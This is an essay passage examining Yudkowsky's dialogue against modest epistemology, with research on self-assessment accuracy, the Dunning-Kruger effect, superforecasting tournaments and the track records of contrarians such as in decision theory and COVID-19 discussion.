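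Most of the gap remains even after allowing for this. Only one story can have the most reviews, so the contenders' chances must add up to 1, and at most ten of them can each have a 1 in 10 chance. Pat would give long-established writers chances at least that high, with 2 in 3 for the novelist Neil Gaiman and 1 in 10 for Nonjon, a respected fan author. To raise his own chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, Yudkowsky would need evidence about 110 times as common among future winners as among the other contenders.

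Yudkowsky thinks he has strong evidence because he has read the best-known fan works and can see how good they are. He argues that once he knows this, the number of people writing fan fiction adds no further evidence. He also thinks hardly any of them are attempting what he is, because most authors show that a character is a genius by giving them dozens of languages or a British accent, and don't work out what a very rational person would decide. This is a good answer to Pat's point about the number of writers, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky can judge a story he has barely started. Pat thinks authors almost always fail to get the story in their head onto the page.

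### Multiplying the hurdles

Pat then asks Yudkowsky which factors matter most and estimates his chances on each: 80 percent for staying enthusiastic, 50 percent for writing fast enough, 25 percent for producing the story he imagines, and 50 percent for learning quickly enough to make up for his weaknesses. These multiply to 5 percent, and Pat hasn't yet allowed for how readers will react.

Yudkowsky objects that the factors depend on each other. For example, a writer who stays enthusiastic is more likely to write fast. Suppose he has a 60 percent chance of writing fast enough if he stays enthusiastic and a 10 percent chance if he doesn't, which still makes 50 percent overall. If both go well, suppose he has a 40 percent chance of producing the story he imagines. If he produces it too, suppose he has an 80 percent chance of learning quickly enough. The chance that all four go well is then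 about 15 percent, three times Pat's figure, though each of Pat's four numbers could still be right. Those four numbers are compatible with any answer from zero to 25 percent.

He also objects that the story can succeed without all four. He might win a large audience, then slow down, and still have a large effect. The stranger reports roughly this outcome, since the story is still unfinished after four years. Pat's calculation also leaves out the possibility that a writer notices a problem and fixes it.

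His other objection comes from psychology. Experienced car mechanics give a higher total probability to a dead battery, a faulty alternator and bad spark plugs when asked about each separately than when asked about electrical failures as a group. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. People tend to give a middling probability to whatever they are asked about, so a critic can make failure look as likely as they want by listing more ways to fail. The stranger calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A project with an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten stages has an 11 percent chance overall. For the project to have a 50 percent chance, the stages must average about 93 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones went well, and people seldom give figures that high.

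Yudkowsky concludes that people shouldn't estimate their chances this way at all. He says he has never seen an informal breakdown in which the conclusion needed every premise. His conclusion goes too far as a general rule. The probability that several things all happen is always the product of their probabilities, as long as each one takes the earlier ones into account. If a drug company knows what share of the drugs entering each phase of trials pass it, it can multiply those shares to find what share will pass them all. A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue offered the Drake equation as a counterexample. It estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy we could detect by multiplying the rate at which stars form by the share that have planets, the share of those where life begins, and so on. The reader was unsure only whether it allows for life spreading from one planet to another.

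Multiplying probabilities can also expose overconfidence. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of ten independent steps shouldn't be 90 percent sure that the whole plan will work, because the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent. Yudkowsky's objections are good reasons to reject Pat's 5 percent, but they don't apply when the stages are all necessary and somebody has measured how often people get through each one.

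Pat should also have found the 5 percent awkward because it is fifty times the original estimate of 0.1 percent. To reconcile the two, Pat would have to believe that even if Yudkowsky did everything right, the story would have only a 2 percent chance of being a great success with readers.

### The demand for a license

Pat asks Yudkowsky whether he has written any Harry Potter fan fiction before, whether he can name one of the community's awards, and whether he has shown his plot to any leading fan author. He answers no to all three. He also hasn't read the fourth, fifth and sixth books, and looks up facts on a fan wiki. When Pat asks what he has written that could justify a 10 percent chance, Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He has said he will try something above his current standing, and he thinks Pat wants proof that he already has the standing to do it. The stranger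 remarks that Pat's estimates for different writers closely follow how respectable those writers are.

An honest forecaster's estimates would also rise with a writer's status, since people mostly respect writers who have written good stories. One reader of the dialogue said Pat was just predicting future performance from past performance. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had measured success partly by reviews. If the reviewers belong to a community with its own tastes and favorite authors, knowing whom it respects helps predict what they will review.

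We can tell a forecast from a defense of rank by looking at facts that affect one and not the other. Yudkowsky's not having read the sixth book would matter to a forecaster if it led to mistakes that readers minded, and he expected the wiki to prevent those. Pat admits to feeling that Yudkowsky is being disrespectful to J. K. Rowling and the best fan authors. Pat also overlooks that Yudkowsky has already started and says the writing is going unusually well, which should matter a great deal. A reader compared this to a friend who says he might solve a famous problem in physics. The reader would doubt the friend at first, but would move much closer to his estimate if he had a solution clearly in mind and was making good progress on the details.

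Pat therefore asks mostly reasonable questions and then weighs the answers unfairly. But Yudkowsky invented Pat, so Pat's indignation is evidence only of what Yudkowsky suspects his critics feel.

### Evidence that only one person has

When Pat asks for the reasoning behind his 10 percent, Yudkowsky says he can't explain it because he has private information: he knows the book he is trying to create. Pat replies that valid evidence should be communicable, and that people with bad theories of physics also feel they have reasons they can't explain. The stranger answers with a letter John Maynard Keynes sent to George Bernard Shaw while writing the *General Theory*. Keynes said he was quite sure the book would largely revolutionize how the world thought about economic problems, and that he couldn't expect anyone else to believe this yet.

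Yudkowsky argues that his failure to persuade Pat isn't evidence against him, because Pat would doubt someone who was going to succeed just as much. This is correct if no writer could persuade Pat in advance. But Pat would have believed Nonjon, and might have believed Yudkowsky after reading some good chapters. At the beginning of the dialogue, Yudkowsky covers his laptop screen when Pat tries to look at it. His evidence was private mainly because he hadn't finished the work, and anyone could judge the story once he posted it.

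Pat compares Yudkowsky to someone with a lottery ticket, because nobody can give good reasons for expecting to win, not even the person who does. Yudkowsky replies that we know exactly how to calculate a lottery ticket's chances. He adds that if an event happened after Pat had put the odds against it at 1,000 to 1, Pat should suspect the method that produced those odds. Pat, who is very confident that the event won't happen, agrees.

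Pat could have made some of this correction in advance by allowing a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky's estimate was right. Pat's overall estimate would then have been about 1.1 percent, eleven times the original figure. Lewis's version of modesty would require Pat to give Yudkowsky's estimate at least this much weight, because Yudkowsky was thoughtful and knew more about the plan. Starting from that 10 percent, Pat should have become about 92 percent sure that Yudkowsky's estimate was the better one after the story succeeded.

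The success should persuade some people more than others. The stranger says that someone who heard Yudkowsky's estimate in 2010 would have better evidence than a fan who learned of it later, because the fan can't be sure that anyone singled out this success in advance. That uncertainty is also the main problem with the dialogue as an argument. Suppose 1,000 writers each privately believed they had a 10 percent chance of success, when their actual chance was 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one succeeded, and could then write a dialogue like this one, would still be 63 percent.

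Yudkowsky also didn't record the estimate in 2010. The stranger says that none of Pat's questions crossed Yudkowsky's mind at the time. He adds that after a success like this, Yudkowsky would say that about 10 percent of his probability "would have been" on outcomes as good or better, and would worry about hindsight bias. So Yudkowsky reconstructed the 10 percent after he knew the result. A reader has since reported that another Harry Potter story, *Rebuilding*, now has more reviews than Yudkowsky's.

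In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of his book, Yudkowsky does report misjudging experts, saying he has both overestimated and underestimated American doctors. And the stranger's main complaint about Pat doesn't depend on the story's success. He says that anyone can invent a crushing argument like Pat's against any important new project. Pat is content to be right about 999,999 contenders in a million. A critic can achieve that by telling everybody they will fail, but that doesn't help anyone find the one who will succeed.

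### Maude Stevens and the competent establishment

Pat says that Yudkowsky has a better chance of making an important contribution to AI alignment than of writing the most popular fan fiction. Thousands of people write fan fiction, whereas in 2010 only his own group and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a reasonable claim to be working on alignment. A bystander, Maude Stevens, interrupts to say that this is ridiculous and that alignment is obviously harder. Yudkowsky agrees that alignment is harder, because many different stories could succeed but a theory of alignment has to meet many strict requirements at once. He rejects her reasons, which change as the conversation goes on.

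She first says the field is much bigger than it looks, because it includes people who study ethical dilemmas for machines and economists who study technological unemployment. She expects their intellectual heirs to make the important progress. Yudkowsky replies that none of them is working on how to give good goals to a system that is smarter than its makers and can consider more strategies than they can check.

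Maude then argues that if the problem were as important as Yudkowsky says, he wouldn't be almost alone in working on it. Pat suggests that grants may be hard to get. Maude replies that, in that case, the grantmakers have correctly seen that the problem isn't a priority. Yudkowsky points out that AI researchers happily discuss it in person and that the most widely used undergraduate textbook on AI mentions it, so the field hasn't agreed to dismiss it. Maude supposes that the grantmakers have studied the matter and plan a major effort once AI becomes capable enough. Yudkowsky asks how they could all have reached this conclusion without publishing any analysis.

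If any of Maude's explanations were true, an outsider couldn't have found important work that the establishment had neglected. Yudkowsky thinks she starts from the belief that someone of his standing can't have done so, then infers that the world must be competent enough to make that true. The stranger expects her to say next that experts have found the problem easy, or that human-level AI is centuries away. He imagines an "Adequate World" in which people have done serious technical work on alignment since the 1960s, and says Maude would be right there. He then asks which grantmaker in the actual world is paid less if alignment is important and nobody funds it.

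Maude's readiness to change her story is a good reason to distrust her, and the lack of any published analysis is strong evidence against a secret plan. But she never offers the most plausible explanation, which is that hundreds of researchers might each have thought about the problem for an afternoon, seen no way to make progress with the AI of the time, and chosen to work on something else. They wouldn't have needed to coordinate, and researchers rarely publish their reasons for ignoring a topic. An afternoon's thought is only weak evidence that progress was impossible, so Yudkowsky could reasonably have gone ahead anyway, as long as he didn't assume that nobody else had a reason to stay away.

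On his blog, AI researcher Andrew Critch described a habit of mind like Maude's. He distinguished people who show humility by giving a conclusion a low probability from people who feel they aren't entitled to form a belief at all unless they copy it from an authority. He thinks the second habit is especially harmful in fields with essentially no experts to copy, such as the young study of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

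### Two diagnoses of modesty

One of Yudkowsky's two explanations for why people find modesty appealing is what he calls anxious underconfidence, a fear of trying and failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failure. He once advised someone who liked physics but had chosen nursing because they were sure they could succeed at it. Another person, who had programmed in all their previous jobs, wanted a job that would prepare them to found a company, but thought they needed three months of practice before an interview like Google's. He told them to try one interview and see how it went. He estimates that about 90 percent of his in-person advice about confidence is to have more of it.

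He also suggests that people are probably afraid, and not just making a forecast, when they expect to fail at something and don't try it, even though they could easily find out and failing would do them no real harm. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue realized that he had never estimated the chances that his own creative ideas would succeed. When he did, he concluded that he had been an idiot to neglect them for so long. This diagnosis is useful, but it may apply mainly to the sort of people who ask Yudkowsky for advice.

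Yudkowsky calls the other cause status regulation. Not everyone can have high status, so people resent anyone who claims more of it than they think that person deserves. He used to assume nobody would mind if a person tried to do something great for the group, as long as they didn't demand credit first. He now thinks most people feel you need a certain status before you may even try. This would explain why Pat and Maude object to different ambitions. Pat knows the ranking of fan authors and is offended when a newcomer hopes to top it, but has no such feeling about alignment. Maude knows little about fan fiction and cares much more about the importance of alignment.

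As evidence, he says that people who appeal to the outside view often accuse others of overconfidence but hardly ever of underconfidence, although both make estimates less accurate. A simpler explanation could be that an overconfident person makes public claims and may lose other people's money, while someone who never tries gives critics nothing to criticize.

Yudkowsky believes he lacks the emotion and says he doesn't know what it feels like. Some readers of the dialogue doubted his account. One asked what experiment could show that people have an innate sense of status. Another thought loss aversion was a better explanation. Most people would take $1,000 for certain over a 1 in 100 chance of a million, even though the gamble is worth $10,000 on average. Similarly, writing a novel means risking a lot of work on a probable flop.

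A reader who said he did have the emotion supported Yudkowsky. A senator's impressiveness seems to him like a fact about the world, and he notices only with effort that he is treating the senator differently. He also finds it hard to tell whether an idea makes him nervous because it is likely to have bad consequences or just because it is strange. If this is typical, people can't easily tell by introspection whether their modesty comes from a prediction about what will happen or from an emotional reaction.

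Someone else suggested that Pat might have a fair concern about status. At a party, a person can win a lot of attention by describing the wonderful story they are going to write, since nothing limits how good an unwritten story can sound. Authors who have already written good stories then lose attention to someone who hasn't written one. By objecting, Pat protects the credit that people have earned.

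None of these motives would show that modesty is mistaken. Yudkowsky knew this, and deliberately argued against modesty before discussing why people believe in it. He even expressed distaste at wondering whether a friend had trusted the Bank of Japan because of its status. Modest people could question their critics' motives too, since it is flattering to think you have seen what the experts missed.

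### When a license is a useful filter

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines a man called John who has never taken a math class and says he has proved that P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Alexander doubts the proof, but not because he thinks John lacks the status to be allowed to find one. He knows Yudkowsky would doubt it too. If Yudkowsky calls such doubts status regulation only when they turn out to be wrong, Alexander thinks a better explanation is that people are misapplying a rule that usually works.

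The rule is most useful when checking takes a long time. Suppose one in 10,000 proofs by untrained people is correct, and an expert needs a day to find the mistake in each of the others. The expert would have to work for about 40 years to find one good proof, so it makes sense to ask for some sign of training first. Fan fiction is much easier to check, because anyone can read a chapter for free and stop if it is bad. Yudkowsky could find out what readers thought of his story by posting it.

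Readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue added that it matters whose resources are at risk. One thought people should feel free to try anything that uses only their own resources and can't hurt anybody, but anyone they ask for help is entitled to check whether they know what they are doing. Another said he asks questions like Pat's because helping people takes resources and he wants some proof that they haven't fooled themselves. Yudkowsky had asked Pat for nothing, but his alignment research depended on donors, so Maude's questions were more appropriate than Pat's, even if she was too sure of the answers.

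A license may also protect a community from frauds. One commenter on *Why Defensive Writing Is Bad for Community Epistemics* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that effective altruists were already very suspicious of anyone who openly claimed to be a hero. The commenter argued that more confidence would be worth the risk of a few more conmen, and that conmen attract followers partly because the followers lack confidence. Another replied that a norm against overconfidence is not a strong defense. No simple rule can list the signals that make people seem more competent than they are, because the signals that work keep changing, and a clever fraud can learn to sound modest.

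Lewis thinks Yudkowsky's circle is too confident about subjects it doesn't know well enough, a criticism that has little to do with rank. Like them, he is fairly sure there is no God, but he finds their arguments woefully rudimentary compared with the best work in the field. Since he agrees with the atheists, he can hardly be defending the status of believers. Someone answered that sophistication matters only if sophisticated arguments are more likely to be right. Lewis could reply that people who haven't met the best objections to their view don't know whether they can answer them.

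Lewis also accepts part of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. He says that too much modesty is common, and so is an overconfident backlash against it. He partly blames people's failure to separate their own impression from their all-things-considered credence. He thinks sharing your own impression is usually more helpful to others. Under his rule, Yudkowsky could have told Pat that his own impression was a 10 percent chance of success, while privately settling on a lower figure.

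### Trying without a license

*My Most Costly Delusion* (2026), a LessWrong post that links to the dialogue, defends ambitious attempts without claiming that the person making them is exceptional. Its author had stuck to tasks that suited his experience because he assumed more competent people were handling the most urgent problems. He now thinks that assumption was a delusion, because there are far too few competent people for all the problems.

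He thinks it would be insane to run into a burning house yourself if professional firefighters will arrive in two or three minutes, but that the calculation changes drastically if the nearest crew is three hours away and consists of drunk amateurs. Similarly, a child in a happy, prosperous family would be foolish to take up day trading to save the family from hunger, but a homeless child in a town where the only adults are busy holding back a flood may sensibly make a trap and catch birds. The child's lack of skill is "definitely an obstacle, but not an excuse".

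This is a good answer to Maude, since it only requires the experts to be busy elsewhere, not Yudkowsky to be better than them. But several commenters pointed out that a shortage of competent people doesn't make anyone else more competent. If you have a 10 percent chance of rescuing someone from the fire and a 30 percent chance of dying, you shouldn't go in, even if nobody else is coming. Another commenter noticed that the two children have different plans. Catching birds might work, but day trading would fail however hungry the child was.

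The post replies in advance that people can gain useful skills faster than they expect, and that a newcomer needs less skill to contribute where hardly anyone is working. One commenter had already left a normal career to study mathematics alone, hoping to work on alignment. That is much safer than running into a fire, because a person can stop after a year if it goes badly. They may well become good enough to help with work that nobody has had time for. But if the central problem requires great skill, they will need to reach that level even if few other people have reached it.

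## How well people judge their own ability, and how contrarians have fared

Someone deciding whether they could reach that level has to judge their own ability, and psychologists have measured how well people do this. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's opinions of their ability with a test score, a grade or a supervisor's rating. The meta-analyses covered more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014). The average correlation between people's opinions and their measured ability was 0.29, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

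People judged their own ability most accurately where they got clear feedback. The correlation between self-ratings and measured ability was 0.63 for skill in a foreign language, where mistakes soon become obvious. It was only 0.09 for skills such as reading other people's expressions, because people rarely learn whether they were right. The correlation was also lower for complex tasks (0.20) than for simple ones (0.32), although only two of the meta-analyses compared them. Self-ratings were almost equally accurate whether people made them before or after taking the test.

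Newer work on intelligence gives nearly the same figure. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024) compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results in 115 samples and found a correlation of 0.30.

Suppose someone's opinion of their own ability is higher than 98 percent of people's. If these opinions and actual ability both follow a bell curve, the correlations imply the following chances that the person is in the top 2 percent of ability.

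| Skill | Correlation | Typical true percentile | Chance of being in the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | 0.63 | 90th | about 16% |
| Average of all 22 meta-analyses | 0.29 | 72nd | about 6% |
| Complex tasks | 0.20 | 66th | about 5% |
| Reading nonverbal cues | 0.09 | 57th | about 3% |

A very high opinion of oneself is therefore some evidence of ability, since in the average case it roughly triples the chance that the person is that good, but the opinion is still probably wrong. These figures may be slightly too pessimistic, because test scores and supervisors' ratings also contain errors. Where Zell and Krizan had correlations corrected for these errors, the average rose from 0.27 to 0.35.

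### Better than average

A correlation can't be used to determine whether people rate themselves too highly, because it could be perfect even if all teachers overrated their teaching by the same amount. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues looked for this bias in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (2019), which covered 291 samples with more than 950,000 people. People generally rated themselves above their average peer, and the mean gap between the two ratings was 0.78 times the standard deviation of the gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 78 percent of people thought they were better than average.

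In one survey, 94 percent of the faculty at the University of Nebraska called themselves above-average teachers. A few terrible teachers could pull the average down enough to make that true, but at most half of the faculty can be above the median, and people also overrate themselves when researchers ask for a percentile. The bias is smaller for abilities than for personality traits, and it can reverse for skills that most people find hard. In 1999, the psychologist Justin Kruger found that people tended to rate themselves below average at juggling and computer programming.

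### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The same year, Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell students on humor, logic and grammar and asked them how well they had done. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning thought that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice that they lack it.

Defenders of modesty like this explanation because it would mean that the people who most need a warning can't rely on their own feeling of competence. Lewis applies it to anyone who thinks a famous debate has a simple answer that the experts have missed.

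However, the same pattern can appear even if unskilled people are no worse than skilled people at judging themselves. If none of the students had any idea how they had done and they all guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 25. The best students would look more accurate only because their true position was closer to everybody's guess.

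*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) argues that the effect is a statistical artifact, produced by random errors and the limits of the grading scale. In the study, 665 economics students in Moscow predicted their exam grades out of 100, and anyone who came within three points got a bonus point. A student who would get 97 can guess much too low but at most three points too high, and the reverse is true for a very weak student. A model with only random errors and these limits fitted the students' predictions almost perfectly.

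*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) measured people's skill on a separate set of trials, so that bad luck on one test couldn't make someone look both unskilled and overconfident. It still found that less skilled people were overconfident, but differences in self-insight contributed almost nothing to this pattern. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) did find that less able people judged themselves less accurately. It used 18 ability tests that a nationally representative group of British children had taken between the ages of 5 and 16. Clearer Thinking's own study also found the effect, but the organization cites research suggesting that the effect may be very small and confined to people with very low IQs.

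The wording of the question may also matter. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes research by Hall and Smith. They asked students how much they knew about politics in general, rather than how they had done on a test, and students who knew little said so. One of the effect's critics wrote in Scientific American that very few people are truly unskilled and unaware of it.

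If the critics are right, an outsider who feels sure that economists are wrong probably doesn't have a blind spot unique to incompetent people. That weakens the case for modesty only slightly, because people of every level of ability judge themselves poorly, so the outsider's confidence is still weak evidence.

### Too sure of the answers

People can also be too confident in particular answers. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, gave its readers ten questions, they were 72 percent sure of their answers on average but got 60 percent right. *The UK is overconfident* (2024), a working paper from the same organization, reported overconfidence on 30 general-knowledge questions among 2,024 adults chosen to represent the country. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that 88 percent of their participants were overconfident.

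Some psychologists think that quizzes exaggerate overconfidence because their writers favor questions on which the usual clues mislead. For example, someone who hears that Rome is farther north than New York may confidently disagree because Rome is warmer, and warmth is usually a good clue to latitude. When questions are drawn at random, people's confidence matches their accuracy better. This is a better defense of ordinary people's confidence than of contrarians' confidence, because contrarians deliberately pick questions on which informed people get a different answer.

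Yudkowsky estimated that about 90 percent of his advice about confidence is to have more of it, which seems to contradict Stanovich and West. Both could be right, because he was mostly advising people about whether to attempt something. A person can be overconfident in their opinion about quantum mechanics and still underestimate their chance of passing a job interview.

More direct evidence comes from Olivier Morin and colleagues, who reviewed experiments in which people could improve their answers by using information from others. People gave this information too little weight in 45 studies and too much in four. Most people would therefore gain by giving other people's opinions more weight, as Lewis recommends, though the review doesn't show how much more.

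### What the forecasting tournaments found

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, and after the first year it picked the best 2 percent, about 60 people, and called them superforecasters.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 that first year, compared with 0.37 for the other volunteers. A Brier score measures error, so lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome about 65 percent would score 0.25, and one who always gave it 57 percent would score 0.37.

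Some of that gap must have been luck, since Tetlock had chosen the superforecasters by those same scores. But they increased their lead in the second year, when luck alone would have returned them to the average. In a typical year, about 70 percent of them stayed in the top 2 percent. The correlation between a forecaster's scores in one year and the next was about 0.65, more than twice the usual correlation between people's ability and their opinion of it. Tetlock had also put the superforecasters on teams together, which improved their forecasts, so their later scores didn't measure individual talent alone.

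The project did best when it combined forecasts. It gave extra weight to its best forecasters, then pushed the result further from 50 percent (called "extremizing"). These combined forecasts beat the plain average of a separate control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second.

Suppose three analysts want to know whether a government will lose a vote. Each starts at 50 percent, talks to a different legislator, and ends up at 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is also 70 percent. But someone who had heard all three legislators would multiply the odds and get 343 to 27, or about 93 percent, if the conversations were independent evidence. If the analysts had all talked to the same legislator, 70 percent would be right. Most groups share some of their evidence but not all of it, so a cautious statistician might square the average odds, which gives about 84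 percent.

Extremizing can also make forecasts worse. Moving a forecast from 70 to 84 percent improves the Brier score only if events with an average forecast of 70 percent happen more than 77 percent of the time. The project had to learn from earlier questions how far to push its forecasts.

### Which side the tournaments support

A commenter on Yudkowsky's chapter "Against Modest Epistemology", who had interviewed Tetlock the week before, suggested that Yudkowsky enter a forecasting tournament and try to become a superforecaster. He thought Tetlock's research conflicted with the chapter, because carefully aggregated forecasts beat almost every individual, and those who did better had usually been lucky and couldn't repeat it.

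Someone answered that Yudkowsky could accept this, because he would expect an aggregate of good reasoners to beat any one of them. He would also expect some people to be superforecasters and to be able to discover that they are, which seemed less likely on the modest view. Tetlock's interviewer replied that no version of modesty treats everyone as a peer. He thought superforecasters should usually pay little attention to other people's forecasts, which Tetlock had told him were 10 to 30 times less useful.

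By this point the two sides agreed on giving extra weight to people with a good forecasting record. The remaining question was whether people without a record should get extra weight for how they reason. The other commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's side would give it to them, for example by favoring people who revise their estimates often or use Bayes's rule, and that modest people would expect this to work no better than weighting everyone equally.

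Evidence from the Good Judgment Project partly favors Yudkowsky. Forecasters who revised their estimates often and were open to changing their minds did better. A tutorial of about an hour on probability and common biases improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent over the following year. These results are some of the evidence Hanson had asked for that such signs go with better judgment. But a 10 percent improvement wouldn't make an ordinary volunteer as accurate as the superforecasters, whose error scores were about a third lower than other people's.

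A commenter called Halffull pointed out that extremizing, which moves an aggregate forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, improves the aggregates of ordinary forecasters but worsens those of superforecasters. He took this as a sign that superforecasters don't practice modesty. Tetlock's interviewer thought it was a sign that they do. He imagined two people who both expect a coin to be roughly fair, watch equal numbers of tosses, and each estimate that it lands heads 70 percent of the time. A modest person would consider the other's estimate as informative as their own, and so go above 70 percent. If superforecasters have already made this adjustment, extremizing can't improve their aggregate any further.

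Halffull answered that superforecasters might reach more extreme forecasts by ignoring everyone else's knowledge. He thought citing the result for either side was cherry-picking. Tetlock and Gardner's explanation is that superforecasters on a team share so much information that each already knows most of what the others know. They listen to each other, as Lewis would want, but they are exchanging facts and arguments, which Yudkowsky doesn't object to. The modest person in the coin example also ends up above both estimates, so this isn't the averaging that Lewis recommends to Adam and Beatrice.

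The tournaments are clearer evidence against Yudkowsky's objection that the outside view fails in new situations. One reviewer of his book pointed out that superforecasters look for comparison classes even for events that seem unique, and that Tetlock advises people to balance the inside and outside views.

Tetlock's interviewer also suggested that immodest people might improve a group's forecast even if their own forecasts are less accurate than the group's. Active traders make share prices more accurate by looking for errors, but as a group they lose money. One of Lewis's readers found something similar when he simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another. Each person combined their own impression with the average of the earlier guesses. Individual guesses were most accurate when that average counted for about 78 percent of each guess, though the exact figure depends on his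 assumptions. The crowd could learn only from its members' own impressions, so when people deferred more than that, it learned so slowly that individual guesses got worse too.

Nearly all the tournament questions had clear answers within about a year, so the results are little direct evidence about who is right on free will or macroeconomics, where a contrarian's claims may never be scored.

### The record of contrarians

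Lewis compares people with a reputation for being right against the consensus to venture capitalists, in that their bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. He credits William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, with the point that some of these people must just be lucky. If 1,000 contrarians each make three bold guesses with a 20 percent chance of being right, about eight will get all three right.

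Lewis thinks other people should take a good contrarian into account without siding with them. Suppose a field's experts are right 95 percent of the time, but only 70 percent of the time when a certain critic attacks them. The critic's attack is worth knowing about, because the experts are then six times as likely to be wrong. But you would still do better to bet on the experts. Lewis thinks the critic should also bet on them, while continuing to look for evidence.

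Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, told Lewis that the really strong record of Yudkowsky and his circle was good evidence against modesty. Lewis saw one big win, on AI, and little else. He considered the book's successes, on the Bank of Japan and the light bulbs, weak evidence, and noted that it also reported a failure, a bet on the ideas of the nutrition writer Gary Taubes. Another commenter contrasted Yudkowsky, who has joked about his "amazing bet-losing capability", with the economist Bryan Caplan, who usually sides with the consensus and had by then won all his bets.

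A count of bets won is hard to interpret without the odds. Someone who accepts only bets they are 95 percent sure of will win nearly all of them, while someone who takes long shots at 10 to 1 can lose four out of five and still make a lot of money. Nobody in the discussion had a full list of Yudkowsky's disagreements with experts, so Lewis and Bensinger each generalized from the cases they remembered.

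The same commenter quoted Carl Shulman, who had written that Yudkowsky's approach had repeatedly led Yudkowsky astray and that he himself had seen fewer successes. Shulman then explained that he credited Yudkowsky with some striking successes, but thought Yudkowsky expected institutions and fields to be dysfunctional more often than they are and should look harder for good reasons behind what they do.

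Shulman thought Yudkowsky had looked hard enough at quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky favors the many-worlds interpretation, on which the parts of the quantum state that we never observe are as real as the part we do. Physicists disagree about this, but their arguments are public, and those who reject it don't claim to have a further argument that outsiders can't follow. Some of the rival views leave open whether the unobserved parts exist, so physicists disagree less than they seem to. Shulman added that scientists have done well by assuming that unobserved things are real and that humans have no special place in the universe. He had not seen Yudkowsky do comparable work on nutrition.

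This position is between Lewis's and Yudkowsky's. It lets an outsider take a side against many experts, but only after finding out why they disagree and whether their way of reasoning has worked before. Shulman pointed out that this takes a lot of knowledge of the subject, so people can't decide whom to trust from credentials alone.

### Decision theory

Bensinger's main example of success was decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Imagine two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone. Causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, tells you to take both boxes, since your choice can't change what is inside. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares of MIRI, tells you to take only the closed box. It treats your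 choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through, so people who follow the theory find the million.

Bensinger considered this work a big advance. He argued that philosophers already had most of the ideas but had scattered them across several fields, where specialists were unlikely to combine them. He said that the writer Gary Drescher, working largely on his own, had used the same methods to reach much the same philosophical conclusions. Bensinger offered this account as one reason people could get ahead of a large and competitive field, though he didn't expect it to persuade everyone that Yudkowsky and Drescher were right.

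Lewis replied that hardly anyone outside the community thought it was a great advance. Some academic decision theorists had attended MIRI's workshops or read its papers, and as far as he could tell their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. One had told him the work was not rigorous and a bit sloppy. He admitted that he wasn't a decision theorist and hadn't examined the arguments himself.

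Bensinger recommended two papers from 2017 as better introductions than Yudkowsky's older writing. One of them, "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, came out in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field. Publication there makes it hard to dismiss the whole approach as amateurish, though it doesn't mean that most decision theorists accept the approach.

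Lewis also found it implausible that the community could be ahead of the experts in so many fields. Bensinger answered that questions about free will, consciousness, decision theory and AI overlap, so one good set of tools could give people an advantage on all of them. That is possible, but if the tools are faulty, the community could be wrong about all four for the same reason, so its opinions on them don't support one another much. Lewis added that the logical positivists and W. V. Quine had tried similar tools decades earlier without persuading most philosophers, though Bensinger thought the resemblance was loose.

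Since nobody is likely to settle such questions soon, Pablo Stafforini suggested a bet. A contrarian and a skeptic would hire an expert to read the contrarian's argument. If the expert moved significantly toward it, the skeptic would pay the fee, and otherwise the contrarian would. The bet would test the contrarian's belief that experts disagree only because they haven't seen the argument, but not whether the argument is right. A contrarian who thinks training has misled the experts would have no reason to accept.

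### Covid-19

In April 2020 Lewis, who has a background in medicine and public health, discussed the COVID-19 pandemic on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. He praised effective altruists for recognizing the danger before most people did, but said that a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity" surrounded much of their discussion. He said that amateurs were rediscovering points found in most textbooks, such as that dividing deaths by cases gives too low a fatality rate while many patients are still ill. They were also accusing the British government of overlooking things that its scientific advisers had considered weeks earlier. If some of their conclusions proved right, he thought, it would be by luck.

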